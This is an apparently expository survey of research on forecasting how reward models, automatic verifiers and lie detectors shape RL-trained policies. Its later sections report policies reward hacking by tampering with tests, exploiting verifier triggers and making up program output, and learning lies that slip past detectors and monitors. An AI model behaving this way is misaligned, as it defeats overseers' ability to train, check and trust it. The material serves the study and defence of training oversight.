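*Personalized RewardBench* still measures pairwise accuracy but uses a different kind of pair. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid it, and human raters gave both high marks for general quality. A reward model therefore has to judge which answer suits the user, not just which is better written.

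The researchers tested the benchmark's predictions on six reward models. They used each one to select among 16 answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and to train that model with PPO. A larger model then judged the results against the users' lists.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank on benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
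| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation between the *Personalized RewardBench* benchmark and the outcome is only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. But the paper cites another statistic, NDCG, which is 0.92 and 0.93 respectively, as evidence that the benchmark excels at identifying the best reward models.

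NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most. Here, the reward models with the best to worst outcomes are worth 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points. The calculation goes down the benchmark's ranking and divides the points in position i by log₂(i + 1), so the first position counts in full and the sixth counts for 36%. It then divides the total by what a perfect ranking would get. For best-of-16, this is

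(63 + 3/1.58 + 15/2 + 7/2.32 + 1/2.58 + 31/2.81) / 94.6 = 86.8/94.6 = 0.92.

The first term makes up almost three quarters of the total. Once the best reward model is in first place, NDCG can't fall below 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. If they are in random order, it averages 0.94, which is higher than either published value. Spearman's coefficient counts every position equally, so InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both outcomes, lowers it sharply. Without the top reward model, the Spearman correlation is −0.30 for best-of-16 and −0.10 for PPO.

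Together, the two statistics show that the benchmark identified the best reward model but failed to rank the rest. Developers most need to know which model is best, but a random ranking of six would also put it first one time in six. The high NDCG therefore adds little evidence beyond that single success. The Spearman values are also compatible with chance, since a coefficient based on six models must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers present narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy as evidence that the rankings are robust, but those intervals reflect the number of test pairs, and more pairs can't make up for having only six reward models.

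The PPO results are a stronger reason not to rely on the benchmark. InternLM2-1.8B was barely better than guessing on the benchmark, but it raised the policy's average score from 0.14 to 0.33. InternLM2-20B was 11 points more accurate but lowered the score to 0.08. These runs had no KL penalty, which may have made such failures more likely.

The outcome measure also favours the benchmark, because the researchers scored the policies on the benchmark's own questions and lists. The two rival benchmarks use other questions and define a good personal answer differently. By contrast, when Frick and colleagues tested Preference Proxy Evaluations, website visitors judged the trained policies on whatever they chose to ask.

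### Mixing policies that already exist

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to predict the trained policy itself. Their method needs several policies trained from the same model π₀ on different rewards. For each policy π_k, the log-ratio φ_k(x,y) = log π_k(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) measures how much training changed the probability of an output.

As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy for a reward r is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α_k, and each existing policy is optimal for its own reward, then the optimal new policy is

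π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(α₁φ₁(x,y) + … + α_nφ_n(x,y)).

The method has four steps:

1. Sample a few answers to each of some calibration prompts, and score them with the new reward model.
2. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios, then use regression to find the weights α_k that best predict the scores from the log-ratios. About 100 prompts with four answers each were enough to get close to the weights from the full set.
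3. Check how well these weights predict the scores on other prompts. The share of variance they explain is called the coverage.
4. Generate text by applying the formula to each next token. If one policy doubles a token's probability and another halves it, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 multiply the original probability by 2^0.4, or 1.32, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A mixture of the old policies can come close to a new policy even if the new reward is not a weighted sum of the old ones, because policies trained on different rewards often change in similar ways. In an experiment with ten varied reward models, Hamidieh and colleagues left out each one in turn. The other nine rewards typically explained 50% of the variation in the missing reward, while the other nine policies' log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in the missing policy's log-ratios.

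In one test, the new reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The existing policies, all based on Qwen3-0.6B, had been trained with five smaller reward models from the same family. A mixture of these policies gained as much reward as training with the large reward model did. Measured by KL divergence, the mixture was also closer to the policy from that training run than the policy from a second run was, on 325 of 347 prompts, so it predicted the result more accurately than repeating the training did.

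But the five smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one, so the new reward was not very different from theirs. With nine policies trained on reward models from other groups, the mixture achieved only 60% of the gain. Best-of-16 with the large reward model achieved 70% without any of those policies. Adding the nine to the original five lowered the result from the full gain to 88%, less than the best single policy achieved. All these results come from one target reward model and one small starting model.

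Low coverage gives some warning of such failures. Hamidieh and colleagues held out rewards in turn and made 50 predictions for them. They counted a failure when the mixture achieved less than half of the gain and also ended up no closer to the target policy than the starting model was. There were failures in 3 of 23 cases with higher coverage and 15 of 27 with lower coverage. The cutoff between higher and lower coverage was 0.3 for simple programmed rewards, but every learned reward model in the varied set fell below that, so the researchers split those at the median.

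Even when the preview correctly predicts the policy a reward model would produce, a developer still has to evaluate the mixture's answers with people or a gold reward to learn whether that policy is good. The preview is also least reliable for the worst over-optimisation. If a rare answer exploits the new reward model and is missing from the calibration samples, coverage can look high while the real training run moves the policy towards that answer.

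### Forecasting the effect of a change

Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't need a collection of trained policies. They forecast what happens when a developer replaces one reward model with another partway through training. Suppose a small update multiplies the probability of each output by about 1 + η(r − r̄), where η is the step size, r the output's reward and r̄ the prompt's average. The average of any feature f of the outputs, such as length, then changes by

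η · Cov(f, r),

where the covariance is over answers to the same prompt. If f is the reward itself, this covariance is the reward variance. If f is the gold reward, it is the correlation between the two rewards multiplied by both standard deviations, so it depends on the spread of the scores as well as on how well they track quality. To forecast the effect of a replacement, the researchers use the new score minus the old one in place of r. If the new reward model mainly raises the scores of long answers, the forecast is that answers will get longer.

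The researchers calculated every forecast before starting 54 training runs, using 16 sampled answers to each of 200 prompts from each starting policy. They altered reward models to place more or less value on headings, lists and other features. The forecasts were correct about the direction of all 20 changes whose predicted direction was the same for every starting policy, and explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. The researchers fitted the scale of the forecasts to these runs. With that scale fixed, the forecasts explained 66% in a new test with three ordinary reward-model upgrades. These figures leave out two altered reward models under which answers kept getting longer, as the analysis plan required.

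The method was less reliable for over-optimisation. In the first 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranked six altered reward models almost correctly by how much the gap between proxy and gold reward changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the observed ranking had reversed and the correlation was −0.77, so a 30-step trial run would also have misled a developer. The order of the three upgrades stayed the same.

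### What each test needs

| Test | What must already exist | Work for each new reward model | Outcome data used to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | Answer pairs with reference explanations | Judge one explanation per pair | Separate public tests, but the failure that inspired the score is included |
| Personal preference pairs | A list of wishes for each question | Score 5,660 answers | The benchmark's own questions and lists |
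| Policy mixing | Policies trained from the same starting model on related rewards | Score a few hundred answers, then run all the policies together | Actual training runs, which the weights did not use |
| Covariance forecast | The current policy, the old reward model and, to forecast quality, a gold reward | Score about 3,200 answers | Training runs made after the forecasts were fixed |

The preference pairs take the least compute to use once they exist, but they have the weakest evidence behind them. The F-score takes more compute because a strong model has to judge every explanation, and it doesn't apply to reward models that only return a number. It is still the more promising of the two for choosing among judges that write explanations, because the controlled comparison supports it independently of the seven-model correlation.

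Policy mixing takes little compute only if the developer already has suitable policies. Training five policies to avoid a sixth run makes sense if there are many more rewards to preview, or if the new reward takes a great deal of compute to calculate. The covariance forecast has the most convincing validation and needs the least preparation, but it was tested on only one small policy over a few hundred steps. It is the natural first check for a modest change to an existing reward model. The paper on it recommends recalculating the forecast at a later checkpoint and tracking the KL divergence.

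## Automatic answer checkers that make mistakes

A program can check the answers to many maths and programming tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier marks each of the policy's answers right or wrong, and the policy trains on those marks, usually with GRPO. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers and their errors. Some verifiers compare the final answer with a reference answer, some run a program against unit tests, and some are language models that give a verdict.

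A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests also often accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

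### False acceptances and false rejections

Suppose a policy answers a hard question eight times and gets it right once. If the verifier marks every answer correctly, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. If the verifier rejects the right answer, all eight answers get the same mark and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer, both get an advantage of 1.73, so training makes the wrong answer more likely too.

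A false rejection can also push the policy away from a right answer. If the policy answers an easy question correctly eight times and the verifier rejects one of the answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. But the policy can still earn the reward by giving right answers in a form the verifier accepts, whereas a false acceptance lets it earn the reward without solving the problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore recommends searching for false acceptances before training starts. For verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances often aren't, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats rejected answers as counterexamples and accepted ones as unlabelled.

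### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that a single number decides whether training helps or harms:

J = TPR − FPR.

Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is wrong. Right answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so the average reward over all answers is (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR, or TPR − pJ. Subtracting this average gives

right answers: TPR − (TPR − pJ) = pJ,

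wrong answers: FPR − (TPR − pJ) = −(1 − p)J.

GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which changes their size but not their sign. Answers with a positive average advantage become more common. These are the right answers if J is positive and the wrong answers if J is negative.

Here are two invented verifiers for a policy that gets 80% of its answers wrong.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
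|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 10% |
| FPR | 60% | 20% |
| J | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Share of answers marked correctly | 50% | 66% |
| Average advantage of right answers | 0.51 | −0.21 |
| Average advantage of wrong answers | −0.13 | 0.05 |

Verifier A marks only half of the answers correctly, and 73% of those it accepts are wrong, yet training with it improves the policy. Verifier B is more accurate because it rejects nearly everything and most answers are wrong, but training with it makes the policy worse.

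For a policy with only two possible outcomes, right and wrong, Rad and colleagues show that p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps that training needs. As long as J stays positive, however, p still falls towards zero, so in this theory noise affects the speed of learning but not where it ends.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. The policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

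| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. The runs stopped too early to show whether noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than such a slightly negative J should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that the worsening policy may have written longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked wrong, lowering J further.

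The two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results, so J alone doesn't determine the speed. One likely reason is that their σ differs. When the policy is mostly wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives much more varied rewards than one that accepts none, so GRPO divides the same average difference by a larger σ.

A KL penalty changes the predicted endpoint of training to the point where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting policy. That point depends on J, so noise can permanently lower accuracy. The effect of noise also depends on the policy being trained. In studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

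### Errors that the policy can learn

Random flips have no pattern for a policy to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared them with systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the question or answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums.

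| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
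| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers. Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. Within about 50 steps, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer, and learning stalled. Widening its tolerance from 10% to 100% made little further difference.

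Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of answers the verifier accepts. If the right answer is 100, a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from 90 to 110, while a one-sided version might accept only 100 to 110. Both accept every right answer, but the one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong ones on any fixed set of answers, so it starts with higher accuracy, a lower FPR and a higher J. All three metrics would have favoured it, yet it trained worse policies, especially with OLMo, where the symmetric version had led only to a plateau.

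Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided region pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's arithmetic is slightly off in either direction. If the checker accepts answers between 90 and 110, the policy is most likely to land in that range by aiming at 100. If the checker accepts only answers between 100 and 110, the policy should aim at 105.

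The two trigger words differ in a similar way. The policy put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working, but with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They trained OLMo with 51 three-word triggers, one per run.

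| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the policy just repeated the prompt. Rarer triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because answers without them were right more often. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau.

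Both measurements come from the policy's answers before training, so they could serve as an early warning. But they require a known trigger and a reliable way to grade the answers, and a developer may have neither. The result also depends on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the verifier that ruined the other two policies did not harm it.

### How the two results fit together

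The derivation of the J condition assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. This holds for random errors, so all wrong answers have the same expected reward. When errors are systematic, the verifier accepts some wrong answers more often than others, and the policy can shift towards those answers.

Measuring J again during training would not solve the problem. The "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so its TPR is 1 and its J cannot be negative whatever the policy does, but it still caused a collapse.

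A policy with three possible outcomes shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives a right answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, and a wrong answer that the verifier rejects 30% of the time. FPR is 60/90, or 67%, and J is 0.33. The average reward is 0.7. With a separate parameter θ for each outcome, the gradients are

- right answer: 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03
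- accepted wrong answer: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18
- rejected wrong answer: 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21.

After one step with a learning rate of 1, accepted wrong answers rise to 67.5% and right answers fall to 9.7%. Both earn the same reward, but the update reinforces the more common outcome more strongly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the general condition under which wrong answers become a larger share of accepted answers. This condition also depends on how the policy's parameters link the different kinds of answer. In a language model, an update that makes made-up program output more likely on one sum will make it more likely on others.

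The J condition can also be too pessimistic. One of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Naturally occurring errors can also be harmless or ruin training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. In another study they reviewed, a language-model judge accepted empty openings as answers, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". They conclude that the kind of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate affects how much is lost in each case.

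### Testing the verifier's rankings first

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had more success predicting outcomes before training. Their policies explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request had caused the decision, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They trained policies with 4 billion parameters on this score and on flawed versions of it.

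Before looking at any policy, they measured each verifier's selection error (1 minus its pairwise accuracy on explanations) and checked whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

Training on the exact score raised the policy's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it couldn't detect irrelevant ones. It misranked 21% of pairs. The policy learned to cite more features, and in one run its true score fell to 0.667 while the verifier scored it at 0.940. Another verifier checked only the decision and ranked explanations no better than chance. Training on it did less harm, leaving the policy with a true score of 0.714, because the verifier gave nearly every answer full marks and 137 of 150 steps provided no learning signal.

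Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiplied selection error by the share of steps that did provide a signal. This product explained 92% of the variation in damage across 13 runs when they fitted verifiers that scored too high separately from those that scored too low. For the same value of the product, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage.

However, they fitted this formula after seeing the results, and its coefficients did not hold in a second implementation. There, the verifier that missed irrelevant additions lowered the true score by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. The same kinds of failure recurred, so a ranking test may help a developer predict what kind of failure to expect. But this evidence comes from a narrow task and is not enough to reliably estimate how much the true score would fall.

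### Error rates that move with the policy

A verifier's error rates can change even when the policy isn't exploiting it. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models judged solutions without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This share is the true negative rate, or 1 − FPR, so FPR rose from 32% to 83%. J can't exceed the true negative rate, so it was at most 0.17 for the stronger model's solutions.

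Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early error and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

If a single policy improved in the same way during training, the verifier would become less useful over time. But Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, and their verifier had no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that verifiers with reference answers also get worse during training, and they cite this result as the main support. They note that nobody has directly measured in RL how much tests on fixed answers understate the false acceptances that a policy could exploit.

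Related evidence is mixed on whether checking errors become more common during training. In one run that used the policy's own majority answer as the reference, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. With the faulty programming tests, wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents.

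Accuracy on a fixed set still has some value. In one of the reviewed studies, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the verifier xVerify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, even though it was much more accurate than a standard maths checker. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

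### Why training records can miss exploitation

Measuring a checker's error rates requires an independent way to tell whether an answer is right. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't always replace this independent check, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, reward and weight update.

Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of a policy's answers. In one case, all the accepted answers are right, and in another, half of them are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the updates, later answers and logs are also the same. A detector that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases, so it can't reliably catch exploitation without also raising false alarms, even with more data from the same verifier.

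The proof doesn't rule out detection by someone who understands the task. A reader can recognise a made-up program output as wrong, but only by using knowledge that the verifier didn't supply. The useful extra information is a reliable label for some of the accepted answers, which Moya and colleagues call an audit.

The researchers tested this on a task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% wrong answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

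The researchers then used audits to correct the training updates. They estimated how to change the policy's weights to make the audited wrong answers less likely, and removed the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts all right answers, any probability that accepted wrong answers lose must then go to right ones. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

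This is a favourable test, because the audits were always correct and the exploit was common from the start. Rare exploits take many more audits to find. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer, but if 0.1% are wrong, the sample must be about 3,000 for the same chance.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier also helped in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Using it in one step out of ten was mostly enough for the policy to improve late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1 even as the policy improved.

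## Detectors used as a training signal

Besides verifiers, developers can train with a detector for one kind of bad behaviour, such as lying, and lower the reward when it flags an output. The detector's errors then affect what the policy learns, so developers would like to know whether the detector's accuracy before training predicts how honest the policy will be afterwards.

### Sending suspected lies to careful reviewers

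Quick reviewers may miss a plausible lie, and careful reviewers cost too much to check every answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a compromise in which a lie detector decides which answers get a careful review. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the detector flags 80% of the lies (its TPR) and 5% of the honest answers (its FPR). They calculate that training the detector and reviewing everything it flags takes about 18,000 careful reviews. The same number of reviews assigned at random would catch only 15% of the lies.

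The experiments use DolusChat, a purpose-built dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

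The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the detector on 5% of the examples, using the true labels. It is a linear probe on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Run the detector on the answers used for preference training, and send those that score above a threshold to a careful reviewer.
3. Give an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards stand in for real reviewers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time.
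4. Train a reward model on these preferences and use it to train the policy with GRPO, or train the policy on the preferences directly with DPO.

The detector therefore affects training only through the preference labels. Cundy and Gleave published detailed results for three policies, each tested on 100 questions.

| Detector's TPR | Training method | Average reward for a lie, if TPR stays fixed | Share of labels that favour the lie | Lies told by the policy |
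|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | GRPO | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| 82% | DPO | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| 95% | GRPO | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

The third and fourth columns are calculated from the reward values. Llama lied in about 22% of its answers before training, so two of these policies became more honest and one became much less honest.

The detector's AUROC of 0.993 could not have predicted this difference, because Cundy and Gleave varied the TPR by moving the threshold of the same kind of probe. The TPR was more informative, since a higher TPR generally produced a more honest GRPO policy, though the change was abrupt. Most GRPO policies trained at TPRs above 90% were honest, while those trained at TPRs below about 70% to 75% lied in more than 85% of their answers.

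### The break-even point

Suppose the detector catches the policy's lies as often as it catches the lies in the dataset. A lie then earns −1 with probability TPR and 2 otherwise, which on average is

−1 · TPR + 2 · (1 − TPR) = 2 − 3 · TPR.

A truthful answer earns 1, so honesty should pay better once TPR exceeds one third. The policies trained with GRPO needed about twice that.

This calculation is rough because the policy never receives these rewards. It learns from a reward model fitted to noisy preferences, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference policy. Calculating from the preferences instead gives a similar answer. The labels favour the lie in a fraction 0.73 · (1 − TPR) + 0.12 · TPR of the pairs, which falls below half at a TPR of 38%. Above that TPR, a reward model that treated all lies alike would score the truth higher.

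At a TPR of 57%, both calculations predict an honest policy, but the policy lied 93% of the time. The TPR probably did not stay at 57%. In the first calculation, lying earns more reward than honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of the lies. Cundy and Gleave did find that the deceptive policies' lies nearly always got past the detector used in training. The 57% was measured on the lies in the dataset, and training had replaced them with lies that the detector was more likely to miss.

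The break-even point is still useful as a minimum, because below it lying gets more reward than honesty on average, even if the policy never adapts to the detector. How far above this minimum the TPR must start depends on how much it will fall as the policy adapts, which the static test doesn't measure. The 70% threshold comes from one dataset and one set of rewards, so it may not apply elsewhere.

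### What else affected honesty

With DPO, the policies lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic TPRs. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't try out new lies and learn which ones earn a high reward. Its rate of lying (15% in the table) stayed fairly close to the share of labels that favoured lies (23%). The static figures were therefore a reasonable guide for DPO, but not for the method in which the policy writes its own training examples.

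A strong KL penalty also kept GRPO policies honest. At a TPR of about 70%, policies trained with a penalty coefficient β below 0.05 lied undetected about 90% of the time, and raising β reduced the rate of lying towards zero. At a TPR of about 90%, β mattered much less. The penalty helps because it holds the policy near a fairly honest starting point, so it would help less if the starting model already lied often.

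A more accurate reward model made the policies less honest. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences. With it, policies became honest only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. The labels reward undetected lies, and a more accurate reward model reproduces this flaw more accurately.

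They suggest that a high TPR works partly by making undetected lies too rare for the reward model to learn from. The preference data contain 58,500 lies, of which about 2,900 go undetected at a TPR of 95% and about 25,000 at 57%. If this explanation is right, more data or a more capable reward model could make a policy dishonest at a TPR that was previously safe. But they doubt that this is the whole explanation. As TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's lying rate jumped from about 25% to 90%.

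### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The method might therefore fail for larger models, whose reward models learn more from the same data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that it worked better for larger ones. At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest policy to 14% for the largest.

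Even these figures suggest a large fall in TPR during training. If every answer from the smallest policy had been a lie, the detector would still have missed 34% of them, although it missed only 1% of the lies in the dataset. (This assumes that the researchers used the same threshold for both counts.)

Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe a test that a developer could run before reinforcement learning starts. It measures how often the reward model scores a random undetected lie above a random honest answer, which is an AUROC where lower is better. This measure is closer to the downstream effect than the detector's own AUROC because the policy trains on the reward model's scores, but it still uses a fixed set of lies.

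The false positive rate also depended on the detector's training data. At a true positive rate of 90%, detectors trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers in the Llama experiments and 1.9% in the Qwen experiments. Detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 4% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that undetected lying was no more common with these detectors, but so many false alarms would undo most of the reduction in careful reviews. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that detectors trained on lies barely beat an ordinary prompted model on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

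### Random errors and real ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separated a monitor's accuracy from the pattern of its errors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to solve programming problems, but a flaw in the set-up let it interfere with the tests that checked its programs. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

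The researchers then subtracted 3 points, equal to the reward for passing the tests, whenever a monitor flagged a program. One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks, and another was the language model Qwen3 235B, used as a judge. For comparison, they simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels.

The simulated monitors, which were 90% and 70% accurate, matched or beat real monitors that were equally or more accurate, both at suppressing hacking and at improving the policy's programming. Wong and colleagues conclude that robustness and uncorrelated errors may matter more than accuracy.

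Accuracy combines the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a real monitor could be more accurate than a simulated one and still punish hacking less. A break-even calculation can test whether this explains the result. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty, including 0.5 for a program that runs. When hacking usually began to increase rapidly, about 35% of honest attempts passed, so honest attempts earned about 1.55 points on average. Wong and colleagues calculated the average rewards for the 90% monitor, and the published error rates allow the same calculation for the other monitors.

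| Monitor | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge did no better than the 70% simulated monitor, though it should have done much better if the error rates had stayed fixed. Hacking earns almost the same reward as honest work with the judge, but more than twice as much with the simulated monitor. The judge's lack of advantage could be partly because random penalties slow down all learning, including learning to hack. There is more direct evidence that the judge got worse during training, since its accuracy dropped by 43% in the three runs where the researchers checked it.

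As with the verifiers discussed earlier, the policy can't learn to exploit random errors. But if a monitor always misses the same kind of hack, training makes that kind more common and the monitor's true positive rate falls.

A second comparison supports this explanation. Before training, Qwen3 235B and another judge, GLM 5.1, had nearly the same accuracy (86% and 85%) and the same TPR (67%). But the policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy late in training but lowered GLM 5.1's.

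Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used in training. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a similar monitor may not be independent enough for this. Three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same policies, not much less than the judge used in training.

### How to apply a monitor

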